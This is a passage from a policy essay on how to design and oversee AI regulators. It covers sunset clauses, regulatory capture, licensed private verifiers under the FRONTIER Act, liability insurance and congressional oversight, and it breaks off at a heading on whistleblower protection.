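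Officials limited to a single term may also try to please their next employer. German constitutional judges usually leave the court near retirement age, with a pension. But an AI specialist who became a commissioner at 35 would need another job at 42, and the best offers would probably come from the companies the commission supervised. Appointing people late in their careers would help, but in such a young field, most senior people have worked for a leading developer.

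A long single term would be most useful for the head of an AI testing office that worked for Congress, because the president could not cut the term short. The head of the Government Accountability Office already has such a term, which lasts 15 years.

### Who has to find the votes

Congress needs 290 representatives and 67 senators, if everyone votes, to override a president's veto and repeal an agency's power. This difficulty worried Justice Gorsuch. A sunset clause makes the power's supporters pass a renewal instead. Opponents can then block the renewal with 218 representatives, or with only 41 senators, since most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. 41 senators who sympathise with AI companies could therefore shut down an AI regulator by blocking its renewal.

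Legislators may grant a power more freely if they think it is temporary, as Vermeule warned about emergency powers. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent.

### What Texas has abolished

Texas has set expiry dates for its state agencies since 1977. A commission made up mostly of legislators reviews each agency, hears from the public and recommends changes. The legislature then either passes a bill to continue the agency or lets it close, and a closing agency has up to a year to wind up its business (Texas Sunset Advisory Commission, *Sunset in Texas*, 2021).

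Texas's sunset reviews rarely close an agency outright. The commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977, after which Texas abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, or about one for every 14 reviews. It abolished another 54 but moved or merged their work. In the 2001 session, for example, legislators continued 19 agencies, abolished one and transferred the functions of another. In 2025 the legislature let the Texas Lottery Commission expire but kept the lottery, which it gave to the state's licensing department.

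The reviews have more effect on how agencies work. Since 2001 the legislature has enacted 80% of the commission's recommendations, and in its 2021 and 2023 sessions it dropped 68 kinds of licence, registration and permit, including those for guard-dog trainers. The commission credits the process with $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue, though it is assessing its own work.

An approaching deadline also gives legislators something to bargain with. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that renewal bills have become "must pass" legislation, which special interests use to make government bigger. In 2017 the state's lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held up a bill to continue the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, while demanding that the House restrict which toilets transgender people could use. Nobody in the dispute was seriously proposing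 that Texas stop licensing doctors, but the regular session ended without either bill passing, and the governor had to call a special session to save the board.

### Surveillance after the deadline

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies, without a court order for each target. The agencies also pick up messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners, and the FBI has searched the results for Americans' names, including those of people protesting the killing of George Floyd. Congress enacted section 702 in 2008 with an expiry date and set a new date at each renewal. Most changes to the law have come through those renewals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*.

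The 2024 renewal is good evidence that a deadline can improve oversight. Congress restricted the FBI's searches for Americans' communications, and Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) reports that a court opinion and an inspector general's review both attributed the bureau's better compliance at least partly to the new rules. But the same renewal widened the range of companies that must help with surveillance. A senator promised to narrow it, but Congress dropped the correction from a later bill. A proposal to require a warrant for the FBI's searches failed on a tied vote in the House.

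That renewal of section 702 ran until 20 April 2026. Congress was still arguing over privacy, so it extended it by ten days and then until 12 June. That spring, Trump chose Bill Pulte, the housing finance director who had accused Lisa Cook of mortgage fraud, as temporary head of the intelligence agencies. Democratic support for renewal collapsed (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*), and section 702 expired.

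The surveillance continued after the deadline because the surveillance court had reportedly approved a further year of collection in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders stay in force until they expire. Companies must still obey them, and the court can hold a company in contempt if it refuses. The agencies can therefore keep collecting until 17 March 2027, nine months after the deadline. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told Michigan Public (2026) that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", though he thought Congress irresponsible for accepting any avoidable risk.

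In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore FISA Section 702, and some senators wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House intelligence committee, urging colleagues to act before the new Congress because "it's going to be a very different 702" after that. Congress had not restored the law by early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

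Opponents of warrantless searches have gained far more influence from the expiry date than they would have had under a permanent law. The agencies have lost little so far, because a yearly court order obtained before the deadline outlasted it. Anyone writing a sunset clause for an AI regulator would have to decide whether orders against particular models should outlast the power to issue them. An official who expects to lose the power could issue a long order the day before if orders outlast it, but a dangerous model could return to the market as soon as the power expires if they don't.

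### A three-year law for AI

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed a sunset clause for AI in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that they released in June and later drew on for the FRONTIER Act. The draft would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models (quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*). Developers' federal duties to publish safety plans and report incidents would also end after three years, as would the Commerce Department's power to write rules about those duties and the legal basis of its AI testing center.

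Developers would have to follow the rules for less than three years, because the largest ones could take up to a year to publish their first safety plans. If the draft became law on 1 January 2027, those plans would be due on 1 January 2028. The center's first annual recommendations to Congress would be due the same day, before anyone had seen how the plans worked. Its second set would be due a year later, leaving Congress 12 months to decide whether to renew the law. A developer that persuaded a court to suspend the rules for 18 months from the day the plans were due would have to obey them for only six months. The center might also struggle to recruit scientists for an office that was due to close.

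If the preemption of state laws and the federal duties expired on the same date, developers would have a reason to support a renewal, because they want to keep state rules away. If only the duties expired, developers could oppose renewal and still be protected from state laws. But a later Congress could renew the preemption and let the duties lapse. The summary of the FRONTIER Act by the Office of Rep. Trahan describes a narrower preemption of state rules and mentions no expiry date for it.

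### Europe's reviews

The EU's AI Act has no general expiry date, but Article 112, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to review the law on a set schedule. Every year the Commission must consider whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. By August 2028 it must assess whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. By August 2029, and every four years after that, it must report on the whole Act, including whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce it.

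The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the Commission will be reviewing itself. The European Parliament and national governments will receive the reports and can ask questions about them, but generally only the Commission can propose an amendment, and the Act stays in force even if a report is late or goes unread. The Commission has also proposed amendments outside the review timetable, in November 2025, nearly three years before the first of the major reports was due.

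Article 97 of the Act lets the Commission update some details itself, including the computing threshold above which the law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. This power lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically for another five, unless the Parliament or the national governments object at least three months before it expires. Unlike a power with a sunset clause, it continues by default, so its opponents have to find the votes to stop the renewal.

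### Who can afford to let a law lapse?

Legislators have good reason to use expiry dates in AI laws because the field changes so fast. The threshold of 10^26 operations, for example, may be out of date within a few years. A deadline forces legislators to revisit outdated rules that they would otherwise leave in place. Representative Erin Houchin, who joined in releasing the June draft, said it "ensures Congress remains engaged" as AI develops (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*).

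An expiry date strengthens whichever side can accept the law lapsing. In the surveillance dispute, that side is the privacy campaigners, who can ask for a warrant rule in exchange for renewal. With an AI regulator, it would usually be the developers, who could demand weaker testing every three years or wait for the rules to lapse. The Texas and section 702 records are therefore weaker evidence about AI regulation than they seem. Section 702 does not restrain businesses, and most Texas agencies do not face companies with as much money as the leading AI developers.

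Expiry dates make most sense for powers that a government could easily misuse, such as the power to order a model offline. Companies would still bargain over renewing such a power, but a president could not keep it indefinitely by vetoing a repeal. Duties to test models and report incidents don't threaten anyone's liberty, and officials would miss new dangers if those duties lapsed during a political dispute. Compulsory reviews suit these duties better, particularly if an outside auditor writes the report and the regulator can update technical thresholds between reviews.

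When Congress sets an expiry date for a regulator, it could require a separate vote on renewal six months beforehand. Members would find it harder to trade the regulator's survival for something unrelated, and staff would know in advance whether they needed to look for other jobs. Congress could still include the renewal in a defence bill, because a later law can waive the requirement, but members would have to vote to depart from their own timetable.

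## Capture by the companies being regulated

Developers who can wait for a law to expire can also work on the officials who apply it in the meantime. People allege capture of this kind far more often than they prove it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, would have an accuser show:

- what the public interest called for, stated so that evidence or argument could prove the accuser wrong;
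- a shift in policy away from that and towards the industry's interests;
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railway regulator. Olney expected the commission to satisfy public demand for supervision while supervising very little, and to increasingly share the railways' view. His letter records one lawyer's prediction and doesn't show how the commission behaved, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof of capture.

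Lobbying alone does not meet the test for capture either. If a developer persuades officials to drop a safety test that measures nothing useful, the public benefits too. Officials may also agree with an industry for their own reasons. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, which spared existing stations new competition. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report that listeners and radio manufacturers also wanted this decision, and that nobody has found evidence of improper pressure from the stations.

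The public interest is the hardest part of the test to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests checking whether an agency has departed from the statutes Congress has passed. This works poorly for AI in the United States, which has no comprehensive federal AI statute.

Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a testing programme prevents $10 billion of harm a year and costs $4 billion. If industry influence wastes $2 billion of the benefit, the public is still $4 billion better off than with no programme. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture, and the remedy is to repair the programme. If the waste exceeded $6 billion, the public would be better off without the programme. They call this strong capture and suspect it is rare.

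### How companies get their way

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known explanation of regulatory capture in 1971. Suppose a weak testing rule saves six AI companies $600 million a year and exposes 300 million people to $900 million of extra risk. Each company would gain $100 million from the rule and could afford a large staff to defend it. Each member of the public would lose $3, too little to justify reading the draft. The public loses more in total, but its members struggle to organise, which *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* describes as a collective action problem. The public can sometimes overcome this problem. In 1980, after the press had reported on contamination at Love Canal in New York State, Congress passed a toxic waste cleanup law over the chemical industry's fierce objections.

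Stigler expected established companies to seek regulation that kept competitors out. The R Street Institute warns that large companies may support rules that raise their rivals' costs. Moss and Carpenter think companies now more often try to weaken rules, a practice they call corrosive capture. Both could happen in AI. The FRONTIER Act's verification duties would not keep out a start-up, though, because they would apply only to companies that had spent at least $10 billion.

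Regulators also depend on companies for information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, and many AI experts work for the dominant companies. The political scientist Nolan McCarty has shown in a formal model that when a field is very complex, even a regulator devoted to the public may make decisions that favour industry, because it needs the industry's specialised knowledge. Dividing authority over such a field among several agencies protects against other failures, but it could make this problem worse if each agency had fewer experts.

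The prospect of a job can influence officials before anyone offers them one. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But officials can also impress future employers by being tough, and a 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found signs of this among lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission. Employers who want someone to defend them against regulators may prefer a tough former official to a lenient one.

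Officials may also come to share the industry's outlook without expecting any reward, which scholars call cultural capture. In *Regulatory Capture*, Hempling (2014) excludes bribes, threats and promises of future jobs from his definition of regulatory capture because he considers them corruption. Carpenter and Moss's definition is broader. The distinction matters because a law against bribery does not address an official who sincerely believes that whatever helps the leading AI companies helps the country.

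### What has happened in AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, in January and February 2024. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They contacted nobody then working for a company that developed general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

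| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. They mainly feared weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. The study can suggest where to look for industry influence, but it cannot show how often that influence works. The sample was small, the table may have prompted some answers, and no regulator was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI in the places the experts discussed.

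One of the study's examples shows how hard the three-part test is to apply. Cédric O, a former French minister, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from some requirements of the EU's AI Act. His lobbying was deliberate action by industry, but whether an exemption would have harmed the public depends on the value of open models, which people still disagree about.

Officials have since moved from government to the companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American testing institute, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025, though he said he would give the money to charity. Neither move shows that the person favoured a company while in office, but current staff can see that government work can lead to a job with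 a developer. Higher private pay also makes it hard for regulators to recruit specialists, von Knebel warns in a policy brief. Most American civil servants cannot earn more than about $200,000 a year, while leading developers advertise research posts at $300,000 or more, excluding shares.

The companies' political spending has grown too. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a campaign organisation with more than $100 million. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival organisation that supports AI regulation. These donations show that companies are trying to influence policy, but they don't prove capture, and in this case the donors wanted different policies.

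Companies also have a hold over the British and American testing institutes, which still depend on their goodwill for access to models.

### When distance from politicians helps the industry

When ministers cannot instruct an agency, fewer of them defend it when its budget is being decided or a company attacks it. The agency then needs other allies, and the regulated companies may be the only outsiders who follow its work every week. Moss and Carpenter describe how independent commissions in the United States reduced the corruption of legislators but then came under the influence of special interests themselves.

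Bringing an agency closer to politicians does not reliably prevent capture. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, many people blamed capture for the failures of the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling. The political scientist Christopher Carrigan found that voters and elected legislators had also pushed the agency towards the industry's goals. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compared American agencies and found that the public health agencies that had built up their own scientific expertise were much more independent of industry than the bureau that regulates gun dealers. An AI regulator would probably gain more from employing its own scientists than from any particular degree of independence from the White House.

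### A market in private regulators

If government cannot hire enough scientists, it could license private organisations that can. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, calls this a regulatory market, an idea she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. It works as follows:

1. The government sets an outcome, for example that a model must not make it easier to build a biological weapon than existing tools do.
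2. It licenses several private regulators, which compete to design tests and safeguards that achieve the outcome.
3. Every developer must sign up with one of them and meet its requirements.
4. The government checks the results and can suspend or revoke a private regulator's licence.

Hadfield compares this with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Authority has no competitors, but Hadfield wants competition because it would attract investment in better ways of testing AI.

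The FRONTIER Act would create a version of this market, in which the largest developers hire licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs). The U.S. House of Representatives text would give verifiers access to unredacted records, staff and systems. They would report at least every six months and send each report to the department and the developer at the same time, so that the developer has less chance to have it softened. The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on the number of verifiers and their independence from the AI industry.

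The bill would require verifiers to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, but they could do much less about a serious weakness that was not yet an imminent danger. The verifier would recommend a fix, the developer would have 14 days to describe its plans, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether they were adequate. The bill sets fines for failing to reply, but not for replying that the developer will do nothing. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix such weaknesses early.

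Other schemes set weaker requirements for auditors. Under California's AB 1405, which the state Assembly passed in 2025, AI auditors would register with a state agency that would publish a list of them and take reports of misconduct. Registration makes a bad auditor easier to trace, but unlike a licence, it does not require anyone to approve the auditor's methods. Under the White House accord of September 2026, six companies promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so companies may choose their auditors before they know the standards. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that dislikes an auditor's findings can leave without breaking any law.

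### Who chooses the auditor?

Supporters argue that verification would bring AI into line with other dangerous industries. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) notes that drug companies do not decide whether their own trial results justify approval, and that public companies do not certify their own accounts. But the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would be more like the accountants who audit companies, and who are usually hired and paid by them, than like the public agency that reviews drug trials.

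Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that verifiers who depend on developers for repeat business will be lenient, and developers will shop around for the most lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, which put competing agencies under pressure to give good ratings. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-Rating Revenue and Conflicts of Interest*, found a similar pattern in India. When a company also bought other services from a rating agency, that agency rated it higher than rival agencies did. These companies defaulted more often, and both effects grew with the amount paid.

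Hadfield accepts that private regulators will want to please their customers, but points out that a regulator that loses its licence loses its whole market. She thinks private regulators are probably no easier to capture than public officials, and perhaps harder, because their revenue pays for expertise. She also concedes that everything depends on the government's ability to supervise them. Weil replies that a government able to second-guess their technical judgments would need them much less.

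Hadfield's argument is strongest where results are frequent and visible. A government can count crashes involving driverless cars and revoke the licence of a private regulator whose customers crash too often. But a lenient private regulator of catastrophic risks might have a clean record for decades. The threat to revoke a licence is also weak if there are only two or three private regulators. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large accounting firms remained. In 2005 American prosecutors settled with one of them, KPMG, partly because they feared that prosecuting it would destroy it too.

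### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to keep hired auditors honest comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Gujarat required polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors.

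For two years, the economists and the regulator ran a different system for 233 of 473 factories, chosen at random. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers later repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the factories. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones cut it most.

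The economists changed several rules at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. It also had two advantages that an AI regulator would lack: hundreds of factories, and engineers who could use a gauge to find out whether an auditor had lied. If two AI verifiers disagree about a model, one may be lenient, or they may have used different tests.

### Which defences would work for AI?

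A hypothetical example shows how repeat assessments could deter lenient reports. Suppose a verifier has three clients, each with a contract worth $50 million over its remaining life. A harsh report makes the client 40 percentage points more likely to leave, which costs the verifier $20 million on average. A lenient report costs it nothing unless the government notices and revokes its licence, which would lose it all three contracts, worth $150 million. The verifier therefore gains from leniency unless the government catches more than about 13% of lenient reports. Repeating one assessment in five would catch 20% if the second team always spotted leniency, but only 10% if it spotted half the cases.

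Random assignment removes the $20 million penalty for honesty, because the developer no longer decides who gets the next contract. It would be practical even with few developers, provided the government drew only from qualified verifiers. But a verifier might still hope to sell a developer other services, as the Indian rating agencies did, so the rule would also have to ban such sales. Another drawback is that more verifiers would learn each company's secrets.

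Pooled fees keep a developer from rewarding a favourable report or withholding money from an unwelcome investigation. The government could charge developers in proportion to their spending on AI and pay verifiers from the proceeds. Officials would then control the verifiers' income, so the statute should fix the formula. The FRONTIER Act bans result-dependent payments to the ordinary auditors who check whether developers follow their own plans. For IVOs, it leaves the details of conflict-of-interest rules to the Commerce Department and lets the developer choose which IVO to use. It also lets the department order extra assessments to validate earlier findings, a power the department could use for repeat checks.

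Cooling-off periods bar officials or auditors from working for a company they have supervised until some time has passed. A year is probably too short to change anyone's plans, while three years might deter specialists from joining, especially with the present gap in pay. A regulator could pay departing staff during the wait, which would be expensive but cheaper than matching a developer's salary for a whole career. These rules would not address officials' everyday contact with companies. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* points to campaigns that address such contact by seeking binding rules on dealings between government and the tobacco, drug and oil industries.

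Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a more direct check in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They would give a public-interest group the same information and right to sue as the regulator, and a seat in its negotiations with companies. Any deal the regulator made would then be made in front of someone with a reason to object. Companies might capture the group too, so Ayres and Braithwaite would let rival groups compete for its place. A group overseeing AI would need security clearance for its members and money for technical staff. It might also exaggerate dangers to please its donors, but it could only argue and sue, not block a model by itself.

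### Making insurers pay for mistakes

Weil, who is also a fellow at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), would replace the hired verifier with an insurer. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, and the insurer would assess their safety, set conditions and pay for any harm the developers caused. An insurer that was too lenient would lose its own money. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, people could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

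Fire insurers set a precedent by backing the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894. They had a reason to prevent fires because they paid when buildings burned down. A writer who works for an AI insurance company writes in a LawAI article that an insurer covering a whole neighbourhood gains when one house becomes safer, because the houses around it are also less likely to burn. An insurer covering several AI developers might likewise invest in safety research that no single developer would pay for.

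Insurers would still need somebody to inspect the models. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers never developed a good way to check customers' security. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* finds that insurers also lack good ways to model the risks of frontier AI. Weil responds that insurers have covered satellites and nuclear reactors without data on past losses, charging more where they were unsure. Insurers could also hire independent verifiers, who would answer to a company that wanted an accurate report. But an insurer pays only what its customer owes, so the arrangement works only if the law makes developers liable for the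 harm.

The largest disasters would cost more than any insurer could pay. Suppose an insurer has $10 billion and a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The average harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer can lose at most $10 billion, so its average loss is only $10 million a year. It would therefore have a financial reason to care about only 1% of the risk. Weil acknowledges this limit and suggests making all frontier developers contribute when one of them causes a catastrophe, as American reactor owners must after a nuclear accident. He also suggests having the government cover some of the losses above what insurers can pay. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public regulators responsible for the extreme risks that premiums do not reflect.

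## Legislatures, states and whistleblowers as outside checks

Insurance would leave the most extreme risks to public regulators, and since *Slaughter*, almost every American regulator answers to the president. A president who ignores those risks, or uses the regulators against critics, could disable much of the system at once. Congress, the states and whistleblowers can act without the president's permission.

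### Planning for a president who won't cooperate

Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully*, an essay from May 2026, applies an engineering idea called graceful degradation to this problem. A system degrades gracefully if it keeps working, though less well, after a part fails, as an airliner can land with a dead engine. In outline, the argument is:

1. Most AI policy places the technical staff, the day-to-day work and the oversight in the executive branch.
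2. A law usually outlasts the government that passed it, so a later president may be hostile to it or ignore it. President Trump cancelled his predecessor's main AI order within a week of taking office.
3. Oversight that depends on the president's cooperation will then stop.
4. Legislators should therefore write some of the expertise and enforcement into statute, and put it where the president cannot switch it off.

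The plan also requires Congress to pass such statutes. The essay argues that a crisis can break a deadlock, and cites two laws from the pandemic as bipartisan examples. The American Rescue Plan of 2021 is a poor example, since no Republican voted for it. The infrastructure law of the same year won votes from both parties.

An essay in Asterisk acknowledges that spreading authority can slow a future administration with a good policy, and that some states and legislators will make bad rules. It still favors spreading authority because nobody yet knows which risks AI will bring or which government should handle them. Delay would do the most harm in an emergency, but legislators can limit it by spreading the power to investigate, report and sue while letting one official halt a model immediately. The essay's own examples, whistleblower protection and technical experts for Congress and the states,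 would not give anyone a new veto.

### What Congress can demand

A congressional committee can question a regulator at a hearing or issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. The majority party controls hearings and subpoenas in nearly every committee. Rapallo (2026), in *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress*, criticizes Democrats for debating how to respond to Trump without specifying the tools a minority has. A 1928 law, for example, lets seven members of the House oversight committee request an agency's records, but the Supreme Court has not settled whether they can sue to get them.

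Democrats gain the power to issue subpoenas on 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the inquiries Democrats have promised. Several concern the chipmaker Nvidia, whose board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November after Trump pressed it to. Congress was asking at the time whether the company had complied with export controls. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, also promised to investigate Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the department that would issue emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act. Some Republicans also objected to Huang's reinstatement, and Senator John Curtis of Utah asked which officials had weighed in and what they had told Nvidia's board. Members of a president's party sometimes question the president, but the majority decides which witnesses to call. By 24 November Lutnick was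 no longer a witness at a Senate hearing planned for 3 December.

Subpoenas work better against companies than against officials whom the president supports. If an official refuses to appear, Congress can vote to hold them in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Congress can also sue, but lawsuits are slow. The House subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April 2019 and did not get to question him until June 2021. A committee investigating an AI regulator might therefore learn more by asking developers for the letters and emails the regulator sent them.

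Congress can also cut a regulator's budget, but this is a clumsy way to punish a testing center with $10 million a year, because it leaves the public with less testing. More narrowly, Congress can forbid spending on a particular activity, or withhold money from the department head's office until a late report arrives. It has more trouble making an agency act. In August 2025 Trump cancelled $4.9 billion of foreign aid that Congress had approved, and the Supreme Court let his administration withhold most of it while a lawsuit continued. A president could try the same with money for AI testing.

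The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which would report on the market for verifiers under the FRONTIER Act, can examine how a regulator spends its money and does its job. The law entitles the GAO to agency records, but it has few ways to enforce that right. In 2002 a judge dismissed its lawsuit for the records of Vice President Cheney's energy task force, and the GAO did not appeal.

### Experts who work for Congress

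Legislators also need to understand the answers they get. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 to 1995, which wrote about 750 reports under a board split evenly between the parties. Asterisk argues for restoring it or building a modern version, because members now depend heavily on industry lobbyists and the executive branch for technical advice. Senators Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, have introduced a bill to revive it. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it would only need to fund the office to reopen it.

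Critics can point out that the Government Accountability Office has had a science and technology team since 2019, and that the Office of Technology Assessment's reports often took more than a year, by which time a report on a frontier model would be out of date. The Office of Technology Assessment also had no protection from Congress. In a 1984 paper, it expressed doubts about President Reagan's plans for missile defence in space, which convinced some conservatives that it was biased. A new Republican majority closed it in 1995.

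The last annual budget of Congress's Office of Technology Assessment was about $22 million, more than twice what the government now spends on its AI testing center. For AI, a smaller staff with security clearances would be more useful than another office that writes long reports. The staff could read a developer's test results, brief a committee within days, and tell members which questions an agency had avoided.

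### The overseer that became an advocate

An oversight committee with expertise and access to information may still not be sceptical of the agency it oversees. In 1946 Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. Unlike other joint committees, it could send bills to the floor. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed", and few committees have known as much about the agency they oversaw.

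The committee often used this position to promote nuclear power. In 1956 leading members backed a bill that would have made the commission build reactors itself, faster than it wanted to. The bill passed the Senate but not the House. A year later the committee sponsored a law that limited how much a reactor's owner would have to pay after an accident. The committee did expose some failings. When the commission approved a reactor near Detroit in 1956 despite its own advisers' doubts about safety, the committee's chairman, Clinton Anderson, protested, and Congress then required the commission to publish such advice. But members who had spent their careers on nuclear power had little reason to question whether the country needed so much of it, and secrecy kept most other legislators from challenging them. Congress abolished the committee in 1977 and divided its work among several other committees.

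In 2004 the commission that investigated the September 2001 attacks called congressional oversight of intelligence dysfunctional and suggested the atomic energy committee as one model for a stronger replacement. The commission valued the committee's power, but the committee's critics object to how its members used that power.

Senators now want to concentrate expertise on AI in a similar way. Chris Van Hollen, who is running for Senate majority leader, proposed a bipartisan joint committee in November (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He would also strengthen existing committees' oversight of AI companies, so the new committee would not be the only one overseeing them. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports a September proposal for a Senate committee to coordinate AI policy. Senator Hickenlooper's office also supports the idea in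 a 2026 letter, partly because it would present Democrats as "the party Americans trust". Republicans are unlikely to help with an investigation with that purpose. The privacy association IAPP relays a report that House Democrats began preparing a select committee with subpoena power before the election.

*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) calls for a temporary commission of legislators, former officials, developers and independent experts. It would have six months to report on what the government should do, which duties developers should have, how officials should share information and which foreign agreements are most urgent. Within six months of starting work in 2002, Baird's former foundation produced a plan for sharing intelligence, and the 9/11 Commission later adopted many of its ideas. A commission could help Congress write an AI law, but it would disband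 before anyone knew how the regulator was using its powers.

A permanent committee could avoid the atomic energy committee's faults if its members rotated, it had no duty to promote AI, and other committees kept their right to investigate the same agency.

### Watchdogs inside the executive branch

The same commission on the 2001 attacks proposed a body to protect civil liberties, and in 2004 Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The board reviews and advises on counter-terrorism programmes but cannot stop them. Its five members serve six-year terms, and no more than three can belong to one party. In 2023 a majority of the board recommended court approval for the FBI's searches of Americans' communications under section 702.

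In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. One seat was already empty, so only one Republican remained, and the board had too few members to conduct formal business. Two of the dismissed members sued and won in the district court. The judge reasoned that the board could not oversee the executive branch if the president could dismiss its members at will. The D.C. Circuit sided with Trump because Congress had not written removal protection into the law.

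Each inspector general audits and investigates a single department from the inside and reports to both its head and Congress. The Commerce Department's inspector general, for example, could examine whether the secretary had halted an AI model to punish its developer. Presidents may dismiss inspectors general, but since 2022 the law has required them to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email without giving Congress either.

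Eight of the dismissed inspectors sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but refused to reinstate the inspectors, because Trump could give the proper notice and dismiss them again a month later. The inspectors had a right to a proper procedure, but unlike Lisa Cook at the Federal Reserve, they could be dismissed without good cause.

Thirty days' notice before a dismissal is still useful if a president observes it, because the inspector general can use the time to finish a report or brief Congress. Congress could also require unfinished investigations to go to the Government Accountability Office when an inspector general is dismissed. The president would then gain less from the dismissal, even if no court ordered reinstatement.

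### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

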